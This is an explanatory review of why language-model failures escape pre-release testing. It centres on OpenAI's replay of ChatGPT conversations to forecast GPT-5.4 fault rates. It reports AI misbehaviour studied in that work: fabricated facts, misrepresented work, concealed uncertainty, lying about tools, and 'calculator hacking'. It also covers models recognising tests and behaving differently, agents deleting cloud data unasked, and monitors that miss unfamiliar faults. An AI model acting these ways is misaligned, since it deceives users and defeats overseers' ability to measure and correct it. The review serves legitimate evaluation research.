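# Do Language Model Failures After Release Come From Inputs That Testing Never Covered?

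## What counts as a failure that testing did not cover

A large language model is a program that writes text or computer code in reply to what a person types. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build and test these models, then release them to people who use them for homework, legal and medical questions, programming and much else. After release, the models still produce false answers, flattery, dangerous instructions and code that deletes the wrong file. Some of these failures come from kinds of input that no test contained, while others involve kinds of input that the tests did contain, but the fault got through for another reason. Adding more varied test inputs helps only with the first kind of failure.

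### Test prompts and real use

Pre-release testing is everything a developer does to check a model before releasing it. In a May 2025 account of a faulty ChatGPT update, OpenAI listed "offline evaluations", which are fixed sets of prompts on tasks such as mathematics, coding and chat, and sessions in which in-house experts talk to the model to form an impression of it. Developers also run small trials on real users and do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail. A grader, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, marks each answer as a pass or a failure.

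Production traffic, the conversations and tasks that users bring to a released model, differs from the prompts developers usually test on. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual industry test set as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts that developers pick for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such a set may be too narrow to include the uses that trigger a new model's faults. Developers also skew it away from ordinary use on purpose, to provoke failures. Models sometimes detect signs that a prompt is a test and answer differently.

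Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public log of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. The comparison did not include real attackers' prompts, which might be much more similar to the benchmarks.

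### Six causes of a miss

A failure that reaches users may have escaped testing for any of these reasons:

- Untested input: no test input came from the region where the failure occurred, a region being a group of similar inputs. A model gives wrong advice about divorce in Tagalog, say, and no test prompt on family law was in Tagalog.
- Too few samples: the tests covered the region, but with too few inputs or too few tries to show a failure this rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the case of a model that answers safely throughout a small trial and reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.
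- Unmeasured behaviour: the tests sampled the right inputs, but nobody scored the answers for this fault. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) before the 2025 ChatGPT update, according to its own statement in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.
- Grader error: the grader scored the answer for this fault and wrongly passed it, as when a grading model approves a tidy legal summary that cites an invented case.
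- Changed system: the software, settings or instructions that users got differed from what the developer had tested. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a spell of poor answers from its model Claude in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs.
- Known and released: testers saw the fault, or signs of it, and the release went ahead. Expert testers of the same ChatGPT update had remarked that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", as Georgetown Law notes.

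One failure can have several causes. The ChatGPT update appears twice in the list. Anthropic's infrastructure bugs changed the system, but the company also admitted, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A change can also affect only some products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes that hurt its coding tool and two related products but did not affect programmers' direct access to the model. Anyone who assigns a single cause to each failure therefore has to choose, and the totals depend partly on that choice.

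A failure is completely outside the tests only when its input was never tested. Williams and colleagues make a related distinction when they argue for deployment simulation, in which a new model answers real conversations from an earlier model before release. They write that when the conversations are representative, coverage depends mostly on having enough of them and on an audit sensitive enough to notice the fault. The audit can still fail on inputs that the developer sampled, either because it did not measure the behaviour or because the grader made an error.

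### High failure rate or large share of failures

"Failures cluster in unusual inputs" can mean that unusual inputs fail more often, or that most failures come from unusual inputs. Both may hold, but the first does not imply the second. Take a million inputs with invented but plausible rates:

| | Inputs | Failure rate | Failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 83% |
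| Unusual | 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 | 17% |

In this example, an unusual input is 200 times as likely to fail as an ordinary one, but five in six failures still come from ordinary inputs. If a fraction u of traffic is unusual and k times as likely to fail as the rest, unusual inputs produce a share uk / (uk + 1 − u) of all failures. With k at 200, they would account for half of all failures if they made up about 0.5% of traffic, five times their share in the table. A developer who fixed every unusual failure in the example would remove 20 of the 120 failures. Cutting the ordinary failure rate by a fifth would prevent just as many, though not for the people with the unusual questions.

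The share of failures that come from unusual inputs also depends on whether one counts failure types, which are distinct faults, or failure events, which are occurrences of those faults. Suppose the 20 unusual failures are 20 different faults, while the 100 ordinary ones come from two recurring faults. Unusual inputs then produce 17% of the events but 91% of the types. They would appear to cause almost all failures in a bug tracker with one entry per fault, but few in a log of user complaints.

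Real data can be nearly as lopsided. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) studied 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps. A grading model found failures in 738 sessions (about 15%), which the researchers sorted into 538 categories. More than half of the categories must therefore contain only one session.

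Red teaming mostly identifies types of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a 2026 paper on measuring very infrequent failures, warns that an input that triggers a failure does not by itself establish how often the failure occurs. Neither the number of types nor the frequency of failures measures harm. One leaked password database may do more harm than a thousand clumsy paragraphs, and Li and colleagues list not accounting for such differences among the limits of their method.

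### Where a region begins and ends

Whether an input counts as "untested" depends on how finely someone divides the inputs into regions. Almost any large test set covers the Tagalog divorce question if the region is "legal advice", and many still do if it is "divorce advice", but probably very few do if it is "divorce advice in Tagalog". The same failure of the same model can therefore be attributed to too few samples when the regions are large and to untested input when they are small. If every input is its own region, every new failure comes from an untested input.

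Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors rather than language models. They divided the same recordings into 14 activities, then 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, then 78 combinations that also included how vigorous the movement was. The estimated share of real use that fell in groups with few examples rose at each step. On a still finer division of wearable data, about 95% of use fell in groups with fewer than five examples. A merged group has at least as many examples as any of the groups combined to make it, so a coarse division gives a lower bound on how much the data leaves out.

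Model behavior can vary even within a narrow region of inputs. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when the request is reworded, even if the intent stays the same. A pass on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about its close paraphrases. Li and colleagues suggest treating a failure as new if the fixes already in place for earlier failures would not have prevented it. This is a sensible way to separate regions because developers can act on it, although two engineers may disagree about what a given fix would have prevented.

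An investigator can diagnose a single failure by finding the test inputs most similar to the failing input, without dividing inputs into fixed regions. An embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The investigator uses these lists to find the ten or so closest test inputs, then reads them. If none involves a comparable task, language and length, untested input is the likely cause. If some do, the investigator reads the stored answers to them. An obvious fault in those answers suggests unmeasured behaviour or grader error. If the answers show no fault, running the same prompts many more times may reveal one, which would indicate that testing used too few samples. If the fault never appears, the investigator should check whether users had the same system as the testers.

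The matching step needs a human reader because the closeness of two prompts in an embedding only weakly predicts whether models behave alike on them. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) measured how often 66 language models got the same outcome on both prompts in a pair, beyond what the difficulty of the prompts would predict, and correlated this with how close the prompts lay. Across several embeddings and four benchmarks, the correlations ran from about −0.05 to 0.32. A test prompt may therefore exercise quite different abilities from an input close to it, and the same ability as one far away.

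### Estimating what the sample has not shown

Once someone has fixed the groups, a sample of traffic can reveal roughly how much lies outside it. The tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for the problem of unseen animal species. It divides the number of groups that appear exactly once by the number of inputs sampled:

unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

If 400 of 10,000 sampled conversations are each the only one in their group, about 4% of traffic lies in groups not yet seen. Any of those 400 would have come from an unseen group if it had arrived last, so their share of the sample approximates the chance that the next conversation will come from one.

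The 4% estimate has a wide margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a standard guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n), where n is the sample size. For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, that is about five percentage points, so the true figure could in principle be anywhere from zero to nine percent. A million conversations would narrow the margin to half a point. The guarantee holds for any distribution, and the typical error is smaller than this limit. However, the sample must come from the traffic in question. If a developer applies the formula to test prompts, it estimates how much of what the test writers might write remains unsampled, which is of little interest.

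The same arithmetic works when counting failures instead of inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how software engineers borrowed it from ecology. If a testing campaign has exposed no error so far, it gives an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input will expose one. But a developer who checks this bound after every batch and stops as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Li and colleagues therefore built a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. It works like a wager against the claim that the chance of a new kind of failure is still above some threshold. Each session without a new kind of failure adds to the gambler's capital, and each new kind reduces it. When the capital has grown twentyfold, the developer can reject the claim with a 5% risk of error.

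In repeated draws from the coding sessions, the chance that the next session would contain an unseen category of failure fell slowly, from about 0.15 to below 0.1. Certifying that it was below 0.1 took 3,045 sessions on average. The bound still held when the researchers had a language model regroup the failures into 451 categories instead of 538, but it always depends on how failures are grouped. The researchers also constructed a case in which every failure counts as unique, and the chance of seeing a new one never falls.

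If a failure occurs with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing no failure in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 tries would get through all 520 AdvBench prompts without a failure 59.4% of the time. It would take about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. Seeing no failures in 520 prompts supports the weaker claim that the true failure rate on such prompts is probably below 1 in 174. Near-duplicate prompts weaken even this claim. If the prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within each family, 520 of them carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

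The formula also explains why developers do not just test on a random sample of traffic. In the earlier example, a random 10,000 inputs would contain about ten unusual ones, and there is an 82% chance that none of the ten would fail. In that case, the sample would include the region but have too few inputs from it to reveal its high failure rate. Yet 149 prompts written specifically for that region would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. The targeted test cannot, however, measure how often such inputs occur in real use. Kaur makes the general point that, without an assumption linking test inputs to deployment, zero failures on the test inputs place no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures may all occur on kinds of inputs that the tests rarely include.

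### Earlier work on errors nobody expected

Researchers faced the same difficulty with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, well before chatbots. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a system that flags web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any, so if the classifier misses 5% of those, a person checking random pages must read about 20,000 to find one miss. The researchers instead paid people to submit pages that would fool the system, and paid more when the system was more confident in its wrong answer. For hate speech, 27% of submissions exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a conventional check that sampled evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%.

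The classifier had been fully confident when it made a quarter of the errors that people found. These are what the paper calls "unknown unknowns", confident errors that the developer does not expect and so has no reason to look for. They also seemed to form coherent areas that the classifier missed completely, rather than scattered oddities. The percentages measure how well people hunt for errors, but they don't measure how often ordinary pages cause those errors.

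*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses this clumping to search for errors. In its example, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. The classifier learns to go by colour, so it labels every white dog a cat with high confidence. The method groups inputs by similarity and by the classifier's confidence, has a person label a few items in each group, and then uses more of the limited labelling on groups where errors turn up. It assumes that such errors are concentrated in particular parts of the input space. If they are, a test set that omits one of those parts misses many failures at once, which supports the idea of high-rate regions. How much traffic falls in those regions remains an open question.

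The closest thing to a direct count comes from conventional software. In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) examined 119 bug reports in detail to learn why faults reported by users had escaped the developers' testing. The reports came from plugins for the programming tool Eclipse, the office suite OpenOffice and the web platform Nuxeo. They judged 83 of the faults (70%) to be inherently hard to find in-house and attributed the other 36 to bad testing. A companion paper, *Field Testing of Software Applications* (2017), gives the same split.

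The most frequent obstacle was the large number of combinations. In one OpenOffice case, text in brackets vanished when a user changed a paragraph in Verdana to bold italics. Only two faults depended on conditions that testers could not have reproduced, and both involved plugins that did not exist at the time of testing. Of the 83 hard cases, 78% needed something in the user's environment, such as a particular file, operating system or network connection. 44 of the 83 (53%) were silent, meaning the program carried on with no crash or message to alert a user who did not already know what to expect. A test that triggered one of these faults would have detected it only by checking for the right result.

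The 70% figure can't be used as the share of language model failures that come from untested inputs. The study covers a modest number of reports on desktop and web applications, and it counts each fault once, however many users it affected. It also classifies faults by whether competent testers could have been expected to find them, not by whether testers had tried that kind of input. One "bad testing" case is a plugin that reported a conflict between two identical files carrying the same changes. The researchers thought the developers should have tested something so basic. If nobody did, that fault also came from an untested input, though an ordinary one.

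## Replaying 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations before release

Gazzola and colleagues started from bug reports, whereas OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Before a new model is released, the simulation generates its replies to these conversations and counts the faults. If a fault appears in these replies about as often as it later does in real use, earlier traffic already contained inputs that trigger it, and the developer could have tested them. If a fault appears only after release, either users have started sending something new or the simulation differs from the real product.

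Williams and colleagues tried this on four versions of GPT-5, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, the newest version, after its release. The team used them mainly to check the forecasts.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers choose a user message at random and delete everything in the conversation after it. They call the remaining text a prefix. The new model then writes the next reply in an environment that imitates ChatGPT. Any earlier replies in the prefix still come from the old model, so the conversation might have gone differently if the new model had written them. The researchers simulate only one reply because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

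An automated audit next searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add what it finds to their list, write a grading prompt for each category and freeze the prompts. The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, sexual material and help with crimes. The other nine covered behaviour, mostly dishonesty and evasion, such as inventing a tool's output. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. It graded only the last reply in each conversation, and for the nine behavioural categories it could also read the new model's reasoning. The share of replies it flagged was the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real replies and compared the two rates.

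The main study covers only text conversations in the consumer app with the "Thinking" version of each model, which is a reasoning model. It excludes conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's own staff, the API (the channel through which other companies' software uses the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also excludes temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Some of the excluded traffic may well be more unusual than the rest, such as a scanned contract or a script that submits ten thousand product descriptions overnight.

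### Which way the rates moved

OpenAI already had a test for disallowed content called Challenging Prompts. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI built this test from real conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The test is a fair comparison for the simulation because its prompts also come from users, but OpenAI chose them for being hard.

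Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine disallowed-content categories across three model changes, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. (The 92% success rate in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* is this 12 out of 13. Across all 20 categories, the figure for large changes is 84%.)

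The gap between the two methods is smaller than it looks. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 directions right and Challenging Prompts got 7. Extremist replies are also very rare. At the GPT-5.2 rate of 0.8 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 conversations contains one or two, which is little evidence for a trend. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation got 8 directions right and Challenging Prompts got 9, so neither did much better than chance.

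Once a model passes every prompt in a test, the test cannot measure further improvement, and it can badly mislead about absolute failure rates. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt on non-violent wrongdoing. The researchers used that score and a line fitted to earlier models' results to forecast 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. The test included real requests about non-violent wrongdoing, so it had not missed the category entirely. Either the set was too small to show a failure this rare, or the requests that led to violations differed from those in the set. The published rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

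### How close the forecasts came

Over 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. At the median error, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or about 7. Part of the high correlation is easy to achieve because sexual content is always far more common than extremism, which a forecaster who knew only earlier rates would also predict.

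The stricter test is therefore a comparison with a forecast that nothing will change. The rates below are flagged replies per 100,000. They exclude one of the 20 categories, remarks by the model that it is being tested, because such remarks are not failures toward the user.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Share of GPT-5.4 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 22% |
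| Misrepresented work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 18% |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 17% |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 14% |
| Disallowed content (11 categories) | 241.6 | 221.5 | 311.5 | 22% |
| Four other behaviours | 121.0 | 51.8 | 95.6 | 7% |

For the formal test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If a forecast gives probability p to a fault, and the fault appears in K of N replies, the penalty is

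−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had the lower (better) penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast. The researchers calculated that if each category were equally likely to favour either method, an average at least this favourable to the simulation would arise 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the result gives no support to the simulation.

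Common faults dominate this score, and two of them have large, opposite effects on it. The simulation predicted far too few fabricated facts, but it predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. The total would favour the simulation if fabricated facts were left out, and would favour the no-change forecast by much more if lies about tools were left out, so the result mostly reflects how those two categories happened to turn out.

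The simulation came closer to the real rate than the no-change forecast did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This pattern is partly expected, because a no-change forecast is necessarily less accurate when rates change more. Developers also don't know before release which categories will change. The simulation is probably most useful for warning of large changes, and the old rate is the better guess for a fault that has held steady.

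### Corrections after the results were in

The study began as a registered prediction, with forecasts and statistical tests fixed in advance. Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts in early March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts, which are the study's main ones, on 20 April. The model had been in use for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day.

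After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. A programming error had weakened the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. The p-values moved a good deal between versions:

| Version of the analysis | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
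|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made OpenAI's own method look worse, which is reassuring about the team's motives, but they also leave only weak evidence that the simulation does better than Challenging Prompts. With nine categories there are 512 possible patterns of wins and losses, and 24 of them favor the simulation at least as much as the observed pattern does (24/512 = 0.047). The researchers advise against treating this as confirmation because they settled the final numbers after seeing the outcomes.

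The April changes did not improve every forecast either. The system card's estimate for harassment, published at release, was equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, which was further from the real rate of 63.4.

### New inputs or an unrealistic simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users' messages have changed since the old conversations took place, or because the simulation does not behave like ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on two sets of prefixes, one from conversations with GPT-5.2 and one from conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Only the inputs differ between the two runs, so they account for any difference in the results. If the rates in the second run differ from GPT-5.4's real rates, the gap comes from the simulator.

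The simulator caused most of the largest errors. The worst was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. With a perfect simulator, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulator generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. Errors from the two sources can also cancel out, so an accurate overall forecast does not guarantee that both parts were sound.

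The replay results are evidence against one version of the untested-input explanation, that new models fail mainly because users send them requests nobody had sent before. Lies about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 for the new model using only messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2. People were already sending many messages that could trigger the fault, and the new model responded to them differently. The largest forecasting errors look more like the result of a system changing between testing and release, except that here the test system was wrong from the start.

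These results do not show that hand-written test suites cover real traffic, because the comparison uses only two large samples of real conversations. A suite could omit nine-tenths of what people type without changing the 2.5-fold figure. Each rate is also a total for its category, so it would not change if failures on a new kind of request replaced failures on an old kind.

The shift in inputs was modest, too. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from mid-December to the end of January and the GPT-5.4 ones from the middle two weeks of March, all in the same app. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as a new tool that draws new uses. They also found that the typical category varied more from week to week under a single model than it did between models. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions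 during those weeks, so users' behaviour may explain only some of the variation. Still, the researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

### How rare a new fault could go unnoticed

Besides forecasting known faults, the team looked for new ones by auditing about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. It found no type of misaligned behaviour outside its existing categories, but the audit could have missed faults too rare to be likely to appear in a sample of that size.

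Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would certainly notice any new type that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. If a type has true rate θ, its expected number of occurrences is λ = 700,000 × θ, and for rare events the actual number closely follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of fewer than ten occurrences is then

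e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!)

This equals 0.005 when λ is about 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives 0.0029%, or one reply in 35,000. The expected count has to be double the required ten because the actual count often falls below the expected count by chance. A fault expected ten times would appear fewer than ten times in 46% of samples.

That limit is low for a test, but in a service that handled 100 million replies a day, a fault just below it could occur some 2,900 times daily. OpenAI's summary gives a lower rate, one in 200,000 messages, for the rarest behaviours that the method can be expected to measure. A fault that rare would appear three or four times in 700,000 conversations, and almost never ten or more times.

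The assumption of at most ten new types has little effect on the limit. Allowing for 100 would raise it only to about 24 expected occurrences, or 0.0034%. The definition of "new" matters more, for the same reasons that regions are hard to define. A novel way of lying about tools would fall into the existing category for lying about tools, so the audit would not count it as new.

The weakest assumption is that the audit never misses a type with ten occurrences. The paper's evidence for this is that the audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1. The researchers call this limited support because calculator hacking is only one behaviour, is fairly common, and was already known to them when they ran the check.

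OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more direct experiment on a related system, a monitor that rates misbehaviour by OpenAI's internal coding agents from 0 to 4. The company took human-labelled transcripts, deleted the relevant fault category from the monitor's instructions, and checked whether the monitor still flagged the fault. Of the cases at severity 3, 95% still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received a 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so although the monitor usually detected unfamiliar faults, most such cases would not have reached a person who might recognise the fault as new.

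If the ChatGPT audit also caught failures inconsistently, it would be more likely to catch one that occurred repeatedly. With an independent 50% chance of catching each occurrence, it would miss all ten only about once in a thousand times. But such misses are rarely independent. If the audit's criteria don't count a behaviour as a fault, the audit will miss it every time, however large the sample.

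### Honesty faults make up most of the flags

Leaving out evaluation awareness, the category rates for GPT-5.4 add up to 1,442.1 flags per 100,000 replies, which gives a rough count of failures in ordinary use. Four of the 19 failure types account for 1,035.0 of these flags, or 72%. They are fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools. The eleven kinds of disallowed content together account for 22%.

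A single reply can earn three flags if it invents a search result, states it too confidently and claims that the task is done. The share of faulty replies is therefore between 0.3%, if every other flag fell on a reply that also had fabricated facts, and 1.4%, if no reply had two flags. The labels also contain errors. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms for fabricated facts, and its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the grader for this category has lower precision. Even if every flag for fabricated facts were wrong, the other three honesty categories would make up 64% of the remaining flags.

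"Fabricated facts" here covers only cases where the model presents a statement as true although its private reasoning indicates that it is untrue. Honest mistakes, dull answers and broken code do not count, so the 72% is a share of only the faults that OpenAI chose to track.

The rates don't show whether most failures come from ordinary inputs, because unusual inputs can also cause a common fault. The 322 fabrications per 100,000 replies might be spread evenly over everyday questions, or most might come from a small group of requests for obscure citations. Williams and colleagues publish no breakdown by kind of request.

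The comparison with Challenging Prompts covers only nine categories of disallowed content, which received 19% of the GPT-5.4 flags. The study has no comparable score for honesty faults from a test of deliberately difficult prompts, so it doesn't show whether the simulation would do better than such a test on those faults.

### Models can tell most tests from real use

To measure how much each kind of input looks like a test to a model, Williams and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The model classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. Most tests were recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook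 for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 said it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of scenarios designed to tempt models into scheming and 1.2% of those designed to tempt them to cheat on a task. It never said this in the mathematics and coding tests, though it identified them as tests just as easily when asked. In real conversations, the rate was 0.018%.

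When a model behaves better because it recognizes that it is being tested, the test can include the right task and still miss the fault. This is close to an untested input, because no test presented the task in a way that looked like a genuine request. Adding more tasks in the same format would not help. But this problem probably does not explain why Challenging Prompts gave weaker forecasts, because those prompts come from real conversations and were not among the six groups.

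The advantage of replayed conversations may also shrink as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% for the original traffic, which several models had produced. Astra received 34 serious flags to Sol's 73, and the gap persisted when OpenAI dropped the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it, so its silence is weak evidence that it was unaware. According to Transformer, a publication on AI, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found so much awareness in its own tests of Astra that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment.

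### The same replay with public conversations

Outsiders cannot sample ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are respectable for conversations two or three years old, and they suggest that many faults depend more on the model than on what people are currently asking.

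Forecasts from public chat data are less accurate for work that involves tools or several steps. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of forecasts fell within about 11-fold of the real rate. In six categories that they linked to agents, including all four honesty categories, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. The public data is therefore worst at predicting the faults that the graders flagged most often in ChatGPT.

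Sheahan and Carroll attribute the forecasting errors to the inputs. About two-thirds of their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and few of the conversations resemble a modern task with searches and files. The study's best evidence for the untested-input explanation is that a sample with little tool use gives poor forecasts of faults in tool use. The 37-fold figure needs some caution, because a few very large errors can dominate an average of raw ratios. In the main paper's narrower set of three models, WildChat's average error across the misaligned behaviours was only 2.5-fold.

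Outside auditors would also usually have to work without a model's raw reasoning, which companies rarely release. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, that 2.5-fold error grew to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most, with errors about three times larger in the five-model comparison, because a grader can hardly detect hidden doubts from a confident answer alone.

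### Coding agents and later releases

The main study excluded Codex because a coding agent may call hundreds of tools that read and change files, databases and websites. Replaying such a session on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For a separate experiment with about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff, the researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood that day, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

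The approach has since had one encouraging result. A replay of internal coding sessions suggested that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, monitoring of their real sessions showed increases of similar size.

As of June 2026, GPT-5.4 was the only ChatGPT release with both blind forecasts and published outcomes. OpenAI had also published replay-based estimates for GPT-5.5 in April, calling the method "still experimental", but by June it had changed the procedure too much to compare those estimates fairly with what happened. For GPT-5.6, it instead compared simulations of the old and new models on the same conversations, so that the simulator's quirks would affect both and largely cancel out. The simulator had also improved by then. When GPT-5.5 answered its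 own users' messages again, the simulated rate for the typical category was within a factor of 1.2 of the real rate for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI made the models, chose the categories, wrote the grading prompts and employs the people who checked the forecasts. Nobody outside the company can repeat the main comparison without its private logs. The same graders score both the simulated and the real replies, so if they miss half of all lies in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast. In a comparison of 15 models from four companies, Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may be "marking its own homework". They repeated the ranking with a different grader, also an OpenAI model, and only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order.

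## Where failures sit in logged conversations

OpenAI's replay produced a failure rate for each kind of fault, but not for each kind of request. Logs of finished conversations can help provide those missing rates, because they record both the request and the model's answer. Researchers have used such logs to compare failures across topics, tasks and groups of users. Most of these studies report the failure rate within a category, but few report the category's share of all failures.

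### Public collections and private logs

WildChat is a public collection of conversations that OpenAI's researchers also replayed. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations anonymously. The original version has about a million conversations. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), they took place between April 2023 and May 2024, and the service was hosted on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models. An extended version runs to the summer of 2025, but its newest model is GPT-4.1 mini.

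*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) presents another million conversations, held between April and August 2023 between visitors to two public websites and 25 models. One site demonstrated a model called Vicuna, and the other was Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. A high failure rate in this collection may therefore reflect visitors trying to provoke failures.

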